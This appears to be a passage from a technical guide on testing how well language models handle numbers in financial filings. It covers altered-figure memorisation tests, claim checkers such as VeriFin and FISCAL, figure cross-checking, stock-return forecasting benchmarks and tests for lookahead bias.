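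Changing the numbers in a financial statement shows whether a model reads the document or relies on memory. Apple's accounts are widely available online, so a model may remember that research cost $34,550 million in fiscal 2025. In a copy of the statement, the tester changes that figure to 35,450 and updates the totals that depend on it. Operating expenses become 63,051, operating income 132,150, income before taxes 131,829 and, with the same tax, net income 111,110. A model that still answers 34,550 has relied on memory. The totals need updating because a careful model may otherwise notice that they don't add up and restore the original figure. The new number should have as many digits as the old one so that the calculation is no harder. The tester should also turn off web search, since the model could find the real figure there, and state in the prompt that the attached document is the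 only source.

The tester runs the same questions on the original and changed versions. If the model scores 92% on the original and 78% on the changed version, the lower score better predicts how it will do on next year's accounts, which it can't have seen.

Small tests give rough results. A model that gets 40 of 50 questions right scores 80%, but its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. A comparison of two models should use the same questions and focus on those that only one model got right. If one model gets ten of these right and the other gets five, the difference could well be chance. Ten multi-step questions are too few, as the 2025 results show, so if the firm cares about long questions, they should make up at least half of the set. Running everything three times, as Vals AI does, shows how much the answers vary between runs.

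A script can mark numerical answers, with a person checking the ones it rejects, as in the short reading test. If a language model does the marking, someone should also check a sample of the answers it accepts. The reader can sort the wrong answers by their first mistake into misread questions, wrong formulas, wrong figures and wrong calculations. If most are wrong formulas, adding the firm's definitions to the prompt may be enough to fix them. If most are wrong figures, the effort should go into improving search and document conversion.

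The questions should stay off public websites and out of any service that trains on its users' data, so that models don't learn them in training. Garre and colleagues keep 67 of their 70 tasks private for the same reason. If the questions stay private, the firm can rerun the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the software that reads its documents.

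## Checking numerical claims against the filing

If a model reports that Apple's total operating expenses were $62,151 million in fiscal 2025, a checker has to decide whether to use the figure. The checker may be a program, another language model or a person. Given a claim and evidence such as the filing, it accepts the claim, rejects it, or abstains because the evidence doesn't settle the question.

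A checker can accept a wrong figure (a false accept) or reject a right one (a false reject). After a false reject, someone spends a few minutes confirming the number, but nobody looks again after a false accept, so the error can remain in a valuation for months.

If a review costs $20 and a missed error costs $2,000 to find and correct, a review pays off whenever the chance that the claim is wrong is above 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%. A firm would break even with 99 needless reviews for every error it caught. Accuracy, the usual score, counts a needless review and a missed error equally, so it is a poor guide to whether a checker is worth having.

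### Judging a figure without the source

Early work on this problem gave models no evidence to check numbers against. For *Numeracy-600K*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected 600,000 Reuters market comments, one-line reports such as a company's sales forecast. They hid a number in each comment and trained neural networks to guess which of eight size classes it belonged to, from below 1 to a million or more. The best network was right about 80% of the time.

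They then distorted the numbers, so that at a 10% distortion a revenue forecast of $138 million became $124.2 million or $151.8 million. The network had to label each figure as correct, overstated or understated. It scored 58.5% at 10%, 57.7% at 50% and 76.9% at 90%, where guessing would give about 33%. Some of the score at 10% may come from how the numerals look, since 124.2 is less round than 138, and a real typing error would not leave that clue.

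Such a network learns what size of number is normal in a given sentence. If a claim gives Apple's 2024 operating expenses (57,467) as the 2025 figure, the number is only 7.5% too low and looks normal. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a newer benchmark of altered financial news, includes a category in which every number changes while the companies, events and direction of the story stay the same. Here too the detector has no source to compare with, but anyone checking a claim about a filing does.

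### Do models notice that a number has changed?

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took real claims that fact-checkers had labelled true, together with the evidence. They changed the numbers to make the claims false and asked models for a verdict. The table shows how often three of the models rejected the altered claims, and its last row shows how often they accepted the originals.

| Change to the number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
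|---|---|---|---|
| Random number of the same length | 89.2% | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| Raised by 10% and written in words | 86.4% | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| Rounded figure, 40% to 50% off | 93.5% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Range that excludes the true value | 92.0% | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | 33.3% | 54.9% | 62.8% |
| Digits replaced with # signs | 19.7% | 25.8% | 10.8% |
| No change (share accepted) | 76.2% | 82.7% | 87.3% |

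GPT-5 accepted 23 of the 213 claims whose number was random (11%), even though the evidence contained the right number. That is a high false-acceptance rate for the easiest kind of error to catch.

Models scored low on masked digits partly because of how the test was marked. A claim that revenue was "######" is neither true nor false, so the sensible response is to abstain, but the test offered only true and false and counted "false" as correct. Even so, the models often filled in the missing number from the evidence and then approved the claim, which is a serious mistake for a checker. They also often mistook minus signs for stray hyphens and ignored them. The test had only 51 claims of this kind, but ignoring minus signs would cause serious errors in accounts.

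Adding an example of each kind of alteration to the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning stricter with every claim. It caught 88.2% of the added minus signs, up from 58.8%, but accepted 63.1% of the unaltered true claims, down from 71.5%.

Models also reject true claims that are imprecise. When Aarnes and Setty rewrote an exact figure such as 25% as "between 20 and 30 percent", Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning accepted only 43.9% of the claims. A checker that did this would probably reject many sentences like "Apple spent about $62 billion on operations". The tests used general fact-checking claims and models from 2025, so the rates may differ for filings or current models.

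### True, false or conflicting

CheckThat! is a yearly contest in automated fact-checking, and one of its 2025 tasks covered claims with numbers and dates. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Each team received up to 100 retrieved passages per claim and had to label every claim true, false or conflicting. The "conflicting" label covers half-true claims and mixed evidence, so it is the closest option to abstaining.

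Systems were scored by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores on each label. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the system's uses of a label that were correct, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that it found. On the English test of 3,656 claims, the best system scored 59.5 out of 100. It was the only one of ten to beat the organizers' baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant. The last-placed team scored 25.57, the same as a system that called every claim false would.

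The winning system scored 96.2 on Arabic, where the only labels were true and false, and 50.3 on Spanish, where claims could also be labeled "conflicting". The Arabic and Spanish claims were different, so the missing label may not explain the whole gap, but the organizers also identify "conflicting" as the hard class.

A checker's score on its developers' own test can be misleading. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest entry built on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model scored 0.945 on claims held back from its training data but 0.42 on the contest's test set, about the same as without fine-tuning.

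The 2026 contest changed the task to ranking several lines of reasoning that a model has written about a claim and deriving a verdict, so the scores are not comparable with those of 2025. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, reached a macro-F1 of 59.0 in English, but only 12.7 on conflicting claims. Splitting each claim into smaller ones before checking made the overall result worse.

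### Checkers trained on financial documents

*FinDVer* (2024) moved the task to company filings. The checker reads a long document with text and tables, gives a claim one of two labels, supported or refuted, and explains why.

Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *FISCAL*, built a small model that checks numerical claims against financial documents. They took passages from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with the evidence attached, and had a language model extract claims that each contain one numerical fact. They then used other prompts to change the passages. Some changes, such as shortening the passage to a summary, left the claim supported. Others removed the fact, altered its value, moved it to the wrong year or added a contradictory detail. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 of these examples to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a passage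 supports a claim.

Half of the test examples were supported claims, and the published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to work out how often each checker made each type of mistake on them.

| Checker | F1 | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 67.3 | 14.8% | 41.8% |
| Small model after fine-tuning | 86.4 | 11.7% | 15.0% |
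| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.4 | 26.1% | 2.1% |

GPT-4o has the highest F1 in the table, but it accepted about two-thirds more unsupported claims than the small model. A firm worried about wrong figures would therefore be better off with the small model. The small model also gives a probability for "yes", so users can require a higher probability before accepting a claim when a mistake would be expensive.

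On the part of FinDVer that tests finding information in a filing, the small model was 75.6% accurate, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4o and 80.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The small model accepted about 7% of the refuted claims but rejected 42% of the supported ones. The FISCAL examples were easier for it because they resembled its training data, and language models both wrote and validated them.

Training a model to work better with numbers doesn't teach it when to leave them out. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), adding numeracy exercises to a model's financial training raised its rate of made-up figures to 90.8%, 26 percentage points higher than after the same amount of training without the exercises. The study attributes this to the model becoming more fluent at producing figures but getting no examples of when to omit them.

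### Finding errors that nobody has pointed out

A reviewer often has to search a long document for mistakes without being given a particular claim to check. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find 4,123 errors planted in 973 financial documents. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and five financial experts checked them. One document gives annual demand for hip joints as 285,995 units, made up of 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042, but the last figure should be 10,428. To score, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

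| F1 score | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B | Finance students |
|---|---|---|---|
| General errors, such as impossible dates | 52.3 | 51.4 | 70.2 |
| Errors of financial knowledge, such as wrong terms | 47.4 | 41.1 | 58.6 |
| Errors of financial reasoning | 38.0 | 29.1 | 57.9 |

The reasoning errors include contradictory statements and conflicting dates as well as numerical errors. GPT-4o did much worse on the numerical ones, scoring 9.2 on calculation errors and 16.4 on figures that differ between two parts of a document. It found 60% of these mismatched figures, but fewer than one in ten of the sentences it flagged as mismatches contained one.

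The students, two second-year undergraduates who each had to search long documents, made the opposite mistake. About 85% of the reasoning errors they reported were real, but they found only 44% of those present, while GPT-4o found 57%. An expert would probably do better, so the students' scores aren't an upper limit.

GPT-4o was old by the time the results came out. The only newer result is for GPT-5, which scored 53.4 on just 56 English documents. It found half of the errors, and 57% of its error reports were correct. He et al. don't break this score down by type of error or give one for GPT-4o on the same documents, so it is unclear how much of the weakness with numbers remains in GPT-5.

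They also left out income statements and balance sheets, and most of the documents are in Chinese. The results are still useful for long filings, because scores fell as documents got longer, and models missed errors in the middle more often than those near the beginning or end. Showing models the whole document and asking for every type of error at once worked better than asking about one type at a time. The hip joint figures don't need a model, because a program that adds the three parts finds a total of 276,609 and a gap of 9,386.

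### How VeriFin checks one number

Hall and colleagues built VeriFin so that the language model proposes and the filing decides. For the question "What were Apple's FY2025 total operating expenses?" it works like this:

1. **Evidence.** The system searches Apple's filing, and only that filing, for the relevant passages and table rows. A language model uses them to write an answer. Nothing in the later steps relies on that answer until the final comparison.
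2. **Plan.** A language model works out what the question requires. Here that is the measure (total operating expenses), the period (fiscal 2025), the unit (US dollars) and two inputs, research and development and selling, general and administrative expense.
3. **Inputs.** For each input, the program looks for an XBRL fact with the right concept, period and unit. It takes the value from the tag, even if the model read a different figure on the page. This gives 34,550 and 27,601.
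4. **Formula.** The formula has to come from a source other than the answer. It may be stated in the question, in the filing's own XBRL relations, in a registry of 59 standard measures or in the text of the filing. XBRL relations list the parts of each total with a weight of +1 or −1, and both parts of Apple's operating expenses have +1. If no source gives a complete formula, VeriFin abstains.
5. **Comparison.** A solver called Z3, which determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, receives these four, where c is the claimed figure in millions:

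```
x1 = 34,550
x2 = 27,601
v  = x1 + x2
|v − c| ≤ 0.5
```

The tolerance is half of the last unit that the filing reports, so it is 0.5 here. If c is 62,151, all four conditions hold and VeriFin accepts the claim. If the model took its answer from the wrong column and output 57,467, the gap is 4,684 and the fourth condition fails, so VeriFin rejects the claim. Z3 also lists the conflicting conditions, so a reviewer knows where to look.

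One line of ordinary code could make the same comparison, and VeriFin is useful mainly for steps 3 and 4. Taken literally, the rule also rejects some correctly rounded answers. For example, "$62.2 billion" fails because it is $49 million away from the exact total.

### What zero false accepts is worth

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. One is their own XBRLFiling, with 600 questions about totals in 10-K filings. The others are 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, which covers tables and text in financial reports. VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

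The study compared VeriFin with a language model acting as judge, which reads the question, evidence and answer and decides whether to accept the answer. On Qwen3-30B's answers to XBRLFiling, the judge accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 right answers and no wrong ones. The study doesn't name the judge, but its wording suggests that each model judged its own answers. If so, Qwen's weaknesses affected both its answers and its verdicts.

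The table gives VeriFin's full results on XBRLFiling. The rejected wrong answers follow from the other counts.

| Model that answered | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Abstained | Share of rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 | 482 | 10 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 50 | 460 | 16 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 231 | 2 | 79% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 436 | 49 | 107 | 8 | 69% |
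| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 92 | 7 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 3 | 0 | 7.5% |

VeriFin rejected all 1,375 wrong answers, which is strong evidence that it blocks errors of this kind. But its usefulness depends heavily on the model it checks. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 questions correctly, and VeriFin rejected 37 of those correct answers along with the 3 wrong ones. Accepting every answer would have been the right decision 99.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for VeriFin.

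Whether the reviews are worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and the cost of an error. A person would have to review 40 answers to find 3 errors, or about 13 reviews per error. If a review costs $20 and an error costs $2,000, the firm would spend $800 to save $6,000. If an error costs only $200, the same reviews would save only $600. This calculation leaves out the effect on reviewers, who may stop reading warnings carefully after finding that 37 of 40 are false.

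The judge did almost as well on GPT-5.5's answers to these questions, with an accuracy of 92.7%. Only three of the answers were wrong, and the judge accepted one of them. The other verification methods were stricter or less decisive. FinDVer's method, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the checker, accepted none of the wrong answers but rejected about 234 of the 597 right ones.

The design of XBRLFiling also favours VeriFin. Hall and colleagues built its questions from the XBRL relations between totals and their parts, and VeriFin takes its formulas from the same relations. When VeriFin finds the right facts, its expected value is the reference answer, so no wrong answer can pass. VeriFin would accept a wrong answer only if the planner and the answering model misinterpreted the question in the same way, for example by both choosing the wrong year. A simple lookup of the total is usually enough anyway,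 because companies normally tag totals as well as their parts.

Some of the false rejects are VeriFin's own errors. In one case it checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against facts for fiscal 2026, and in another it treated property net of depreciation as the gross figure and adjusted it again. The counts in the table also suggest another cause. The expected value shouldn't depend on which model answered, so VeriFin shouldn't reject more of a weak model's 108 right answers than of GPT-5.5's 597. The scoring may have accepted some near misses that fall outside VeriFin's tolerance. The planner's output may also have varied between runs.

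The other two question sets are a better test of ordinary work, and VeriFin often abstained on them. Depending on the model, it gave no verdict on 12 to 34 of the 67 FinanceBench questions and 80 to 152 of the 403 TAT-DQA questions. Sometimes it found no formula, and sometimes it couldn't match values in the filing to the right concepts. Because 19 of the registry's 59 measures are specific to FinanceBench, abstentions could well be more common on questions that VeriFin's designers had not seen.

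Those abstentions are also part of how VeriFin avoided false accepts. GPT-5.5 gave at least 31 wrong answers on TAT-DQA, and VeriFin rejected about 12 of them. Most of the rest must be among the 80 answers on which it abstained. This is fine for a firm, provided that someone looks at those 80.

The judge accepted about 66 of GPT-5.5's 67 FinanceBench answers, including 9 wrong ones, and nearly all of the 403 on TAT-DQA, including 31 wrong ones. The exact counts are uncertain because the judge's scores imply 10 wrong FinanceBench answers and FinDVer's imply 18, although both methods supposedly checked the same answers.

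### Sending rejected answers back to the model

A rejected answer can go back to the model with a request to try again. When Hall and colleagues sent only a general request, Qwen3-30B corrected 6.5% of its wrong XBRLFiling answers. When they added the solver's diagnosis, which included the filed values and the conflicting condition, it corrected 46.3% at the first attempt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 23.1% and 40.5%. The two kinds of request were tested on different sets of answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Also, a model that receives the right inputs and the formula has little left to do except the arithmetic.

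The experiment covered only wrong answers. In practice, some rejected answers are right, and a system can't separate them from the wrong ones. With GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling, 37 of the 40 rejected answers were right, and the diagnosis for many of them would have contained the wrong year or the wrong concept. A model that followed such a diagnosis would replace a right answer with a wrong one, which VeriFin would then accept. Automatic repair is therefore safer with weak models, whose rejected answers are mostly wrong. With a strong model, a person should check the rejected answers before any repair.

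### Cross-checking figures that appear more than once

*Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao et al., 2025) found that more than 20% of the numerical facts in disclosure documents appear several times. The mining company BHP, for instance, gives its net assets of $49,120 million in three tables of its 2024 annual report. If those figures differed, at least one would be wrong.

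Finding which figures should match is the hard part. A report with 3,000 numerals contains about 4.5 million pairs, far too many for a language model to read one by one. Pang and colleagues first give each numeral an embedding based on its whole table, including its row, column and surrounding text. They keep only pairs with similar embeddings, and a larger model decides whether each remaining pair states the same fact. A simple rule then compares the values.

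Embeddings are weak at comparing sizes, but here they only have to capture what a figure measures, and the rule handles its size. The system matched figures with an F1 of about 90 and took 40.8 seconds per document on four consumer graphics cards. The F1 measures how well the system pairs figures, not the share of real inconsistencies it would find. An earlier tool of this kind, AutoCheck, reduced auditors' working hours by 52% to 68%.

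### A procedure in four layers

The cheap and exact checks should come first, so that people see only what these can't settle.

1. **Recompute the totals.** A program adds up every total, difference and percentage in the model's output from the parts it reports. This costs almost nothing, and a mismatch always means that something needs attention, even if it is only rounding.
2. **Cross-check repeated figures.** Net income should be the same in the income statement, the cash flow statement and the text of the model's summary.
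3. **Check the tagged facts.** For each figure, the program compares the concept, period, unit and value with the XBRL fact. It should allow for the precision of the claim, so that "$62.2 billion" passes and "$62.3 billion" does not.
4. **Send the rest to a person.** This includes every rejection, every abstention and every claim that depends on a definition.

Each layer catches errors that the ones before it miss, as these claims about Apple's fiscal 2025 show, in millions of dollars.

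| Claim | Problem | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses of 61,151 | Dropped carry | Recomputed total is 62,151 |
| Net income of 112,100 in a summary | Swapped digits | Both statements in the filing have 112,010 |
| Revenue of 391,035, costs of 210,352 and gross profit of 180,683 | The whole 2024 column | Totals add up, but the tagged facts for 2025 differ |
| "2025" sales of 435,617 | Calendar year, not fiscal year | No annual fact matches, so a person decides what the question meant |

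How much a person still has to check varies a lot with the questions. VeriFin accepted 93% of GPT-5.5's answers on XBRLFiling, 70% on TAT-DQA and about half on FinanceBench, leaving the rest for someone to read. Each answer left for review should come with the claim, the page and row of the evidence, and the condition that failed, because a reviewer who has to start from the whole filing will take much longer than a few minutes.

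A language model acting as judge can help sort this queue, for example by putting the claims it flags as doubtful at the top. It shouldn't remove any claims, because these judges approved so many wrong figures.

A firm should test a checker with planted errors before relying on it. It can take 100 figures that people have already confirmed, change half of them in the ways that models typically get them wrong (the neighbouring year, a lost minus sign, a wrong scale, two swapped digits), and count the false accepts and false rejects separately. The figures should come from documents that were not used to build the checker. With only 50 planted errors, the true false-accept rate could still be 6% even if the checker catches them all. The firm should repeat the test when the answering model changes, because a better model makes fewer errors, so a larger share of the checker's warnings will be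 false.

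## Using figures to predict returns and earnings

Investors use the figures in a filing to forecast a share's return (the percentage change in its price) and the company's next earnings. Language models can attempt both forecasts from numbers given in text, in a table of fundamentals (accounting measures such as revenue, margins and debt), or as a series of past prices.

### Text, tables and price series

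Figures in text are scattered through reports, news items and transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present the quarter's results and answer questions. The model has to find a sentence like "Revenue rose 6% to $416 billion" among thousands of others, read the figures correctly and work out what to compare them with, such as last year's result or the one analysts expected.

A table of fundamentals can give raw values (Apple's revenue of 416,161), changes (growth of 6.43%) or ranks. If Apple grew faster than 70% of the companies that reported on the same day, its rank for growth is 0.7. Raw values leave the most arithmetic to the model and ranks the least. *Grounding Long Financial Text with Semantically-Enriched Tables via Multimodal Learning* (2026) describes a network that predicts whether earnings will rise or fall. The network turns each row's label into a text embedding and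 passes the value through a separate small network. The small network's last step limits its output to between −1 and 1, so 391,035 and 416,161 could come out nearly identical unless someone rescales them first.

A price series must be written as tokens before a language model can read it. Suppose a share closes at $250.00, $253.00, $250.98 and $262.53 on four days, giving returns of +1.2%, −0.8% and +4.6%.

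| Form | What the model reads | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Digit strings | 250.00, 253.00, 250.98, 262.53 | Nothing, but the model has to work out the changes |
| Bins half a point wide, with bin 200 starting at zero | 202, 198, 209 | Differences within half a point |
| Up and down symbols in whole points | U2, D1, U5 | Differences within a point |

Converting figures into bins or symbols turns forecasting into next-token prediction, which language models already do. In *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe StockGPT, which sorts daily returns into bins numbered 0 to 401. In a simulation on past data, buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and betting against the lowest tenth earned 119% a year. They also warn that results depend on how the numbers are formatted. Putting spaces between digits helped GPT-3 but hurt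 Llama 2, which already splits numbers into single digits.

Small trading costs can remove much of such a profit. Zhang and Zhang calculate that a strategy earning 0.30% a day makes about 113% in a year of 252 trading days. A cost of 0.10% a day from illiquid shares would reduce that to 65%.

It is unclear whether language models improve price forecasts. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, found no established evidence that language models predict the next values in a sequence of numbers more accurately than specialized models do. They cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

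### NumHTML: teaching a model about numbers first

In *NumHTML*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether training a model on numbers improves forecasts from earnings calls. They further trained a version of BERT on two tasks. In the first, the model used the words around a hidden number, as in "Sales were ___ billion", to classify it as an amount of money, a date, a percentage or something else. In the second, it picked the largest of five similar numbers of the same type, such as $1.2, $2.5, $5, $9.8 and $9.9. Wallace and colleagues had used much the same test in 2019.

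Training on the category task alone left accuracy on the largest-of-five test at 88%. Training on the size task raised it to 94%. Years were hardest, probably because they are all close together, and accuracy on them rose from 71% to 85%.

The full system then processed 576 earnings calls by S&P 500 companies. It averaged the word vectors in each sentence, added 27 measurements of the speaker's voice, and predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the following 3 to 30 days. It also learned to predict volatility, which the next section covers. The score below is the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

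| Days ahead | Without number training | With number training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.282 | 0.325 |
| 7 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| 15 | 0.199 | 0.206 |
| 30 | 0.130 | 0.136 |

Number training improved the score at every horizon, but by more than 0.01 only at three days. The test set was a fifth of the calls, or about 115, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.09, twice the largest gain. The statistically significant improvements were over a rival system, not over NumHTML without number training. The rival also had no number training, and it scored 0.321 at three days.

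The results were similar in simulated trading, where NumHTML made a profit of $77.81, compared with $75.73 for the best rival and $36.59 for buying every share. Adding only the number training to the group's earlier model, which treated numbers as words, raised its profit from $72.47 to $73.90. The simulation had no trading fees and bought one share of each company, so expensive shares had more effect on the profit.

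### Rank correlation

The usual measure of a stock forecast is rank correlation, which finance calls RankIC. Suppose five companies report on one day. A model ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their returns turn out to rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. For n companies without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

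This gives 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, a useless one about 0, and a reversed one −1.

Real forecasts score far lower than the five-stock example. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on 45,964 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024, and the best models reached correlations between 0.07 and 0.08. If scores and returns roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.07 means putting about 52 in 100 pairs of stocks in the right order, compared with eight in ten in the example.

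### Thirteen models and 45,964 filings

Each model read the section of the 10-Q in which management discusses the results (median length 6,494 words) and scored the share from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with abnormal returns, meaning the share's return minus the market's. They calculated a rank correlation for each day with at least five usable filings, then averaged the daily correlations.

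Every model was run with five sets of inputs. The ranks in the table covered eleven measures, such as revenue, debt and net margin, and their changes over a year. The averages below come from the 13 models' individual scores.

| Inputs | Filing day, average of 13 models | Next day, average of 13 models | Filing day, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| Ranks only | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.060 |
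| Text and analysts' expectations | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.061 |
| Text and ranks | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.076 |
| All three | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.074 |

Adding the ranks to the text raised the filing-day correlation by 0.0089 and the next-day correlation by 0.0098. The group calculated these gains from day-by-day comparisons, so they differ slightly from the gaps in the table. Both gains are more than 2.5 times their standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance.

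The gain is weak evidence for numeracy because the ranks already include the comparison between firms. A model that receives a growth rank of 0.7 doesn't have to find two revenue figures, divide them or look at any other company. For the next day, the ranks alone did at least as well as the ranks with thousands of words of text. The study didn't test the models on the same measures as raw figures, which would have shown how much of the calculation and comparison they could do themselves.

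Including analysts' expectations in the prompt didn't help on average. Share prices react to the difference between results and expectations, but the forecasts were for the following quarter, so the model couldn't use them to work out whether the reported quarter had beaten expectations.

The filing-day figures also overstate what a trader could earn. A daily return runs from one market close to the next, so if a company files at noon, that day's return includes the morning before the report was public. Many companies also announce their earnings before they file. The fifth of shares that Qwen2.5-14B scored highest beat the fifth it scored lowest by 0.76% on the filing day, but part of that gap had probably opened before the filing.

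Even the better models were unreliable from day to day. The published statistics for Qwen3-32B with text and ranks imply about 1,300 filing days and a standard deviation of roughly 0.30 around the average of 0.076, so its ranking would have been worse than random on about 40% of days.

As a group, models trained for finance had a small lead on the filing day but no reliable lead the next day. The highest individual scores all came from general-purpose Qwen models. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues included no frontier model, so the results don't show what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do with the same filings.

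### Masked names and shuffled ranks

A model that read about a company's share price during training might recognize the company and recall what happened to the price. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced names, tickers, dates and years with placeholders and ran Qwen3-32B again. They also gave some filings the ranks of a different company that had filed on the same day.

| Inputs to Qwen3-32B | Filing day | Next day |
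|---|---|---|
| Text and ranks, nothing masked | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Masked text | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Masked text with the right ranks | 0.072 | 0.028 |
| Masked text with another company's ranks | 0.049 | 0.011 |

The wrong ranks made the forecast worse than no ranks, so the model was using them together with the text. Masking lowered the score only a little on the filing day but by more than a quarter on the next day. Some of that loss may have come from keeping the model from using what it had memorized, and some may have come from removing useful context.

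However, the mask left all the other text and figures in place, so the model could still have recognized the company. For example, a report that mentions the iPhone and quarterly sales of $124,300 million can only be Apple's. The experiment rules out only a simple lookup by name and date.

### Ridge regression and the earnings forecasts

Ridge regression is a standard statistical baseline. Like ordinary regression, it predicts the return as a weighted sum of the inputs, but it adds a penalty for large weights:

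total error = sum of (actual return − predicted return)² + λ × sum of (weights)²

In ridge regression, a larger λ pulls the weights towards zero, which makes the model less likely to fit noise. On reports from 2013 to 2024, ridge regression on fundamentals and expectations scored 0.071, and adding features from the text raised this to 0.074. Qwen3-32B scored 0.101 without training on returns. On the days when both models had scores, its lead was about three times the standard error of the difference.

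The comparison is uneven, because ridge regression was trained only on years before each test, while Qwen3 came out in 2025 and its training data may have covered all the test years. With the same inputs, Qwen3-32B also scored higher in 2013–2024 than over the whole period (0.074), possibly because more was written online about recent years, which gave the model more to memorize. Comparing ridge regression with the masked version would have been fairer.

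The models did less well at forecasting next-quarter earnings per share. The best of them beat the median analyst on 40% to 43% of the filings and beat the best analyst on 22% to 25%. Their forecasts fell inside the range of the analysts' forecasts only 41.1% of the time.

In a second version, the model started from the analysts' average and proposed an adjustment. This moved 59.5% of forecasts inside the range but made them less accurate. The reported increase in average error, 10.8, is hard to believe if the unit is dollars, because the prompt limited the adjustment to $3 in either direction and Apple earned $7.49 a share in all of fiscal 2025. A few extreme cases or mismatched units may explain it.

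### "Thinking" models and short-term returns

Sodha (2025), in *When Reasoning Fails*, gave models tables of standardized price indicators for Indian shares, such as recent momentum and volatility, and asked for the next day's returns. The study compared GPT-5, which was allowed 512 reasoning tokens, with GPT-4o-mini, which answered directly, and a ridge regression fitted to the previous 48 months of data.

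GPT-5's rankings got worse as the number of shares in a request rose from 5 to 36. This is plausible, since 512 tokens leave only about 14 per share when there are 36. No model ranked shares significantly better than ridge regression at any size. On squared error, however, the paper contradicts itself. Its summary says that models seldom beat ridge regression, but its tests show a significant difference for all 20 language-model variants, which the text interprets as smaller errors.

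Both results can be true. Next-day returns are mostly noise, so a forecast close to zero for every share has a small squared error but doesn't help an investor choose which share to buy. Zhang and Zhang similarly warn that forecasting tomorrow's price to be the same as today's usually gives a small error but is useless for trading.

After trading costs, ridge regression had a Sharpe ratio of 4.2, compared with 1.5 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.4 for the better version of GPT-5. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. A ratio above 4 after costs is so high for a simple model using public prices that the simulation probably overstated performance, and the ranking of the models is more believable than the ratios themselves.

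### Why good arithmetic isn't enough

Most of a short-term return comes from events that no filing contains. Ridge regression makes no arithmetic mistakes, yet its correlation was only 0.07, which explains about 0.07² = 0.5% of the variation in ranks. Anyone can also calculate 416,161 ÷ 391,035 − 1, so by the time a model has worked out that Apple's sales grew by 6.43%, other investors have probably acted on it.

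Even people who know the news in advance find it hard to profit from it. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which people saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page before betting on the market. They bet correctly 51.5% of the time, and 16% of them lost all their money.

Relationships between figures and returns also change over time. For example, the same strong employment figure can lift shares when inflation is falling and depress them when investors fear higher interest rates. A model that learned the relationship in one period will apply it in the other, where it doesn't hold, even if its arithmetic is correct.

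A third problem is that if a model has memorised what happened, a test on past data measures its recall as well as its ability to predict.

### How to test for remembered outcomes

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests whether Llama-3.3-70B can recall if a company's share price went up or down on a given date. The prompt contains only the company's name, ticker and the date, and the model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The test adds the probabilities of "up" and "down". A total near 1 means the model is giving a direction instead of "unknown", and it can only have learned that direction in training.

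Kodak is an extreme case. On 28 July 2020 it announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. When asked only about Kodak and 29 July, without the headline, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. A backtest that showed the model the loan headline would count this answer as a correct forecast, even though the model didn't need the headline to give it.

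The test for a whole set of forecasts is a regression:

return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

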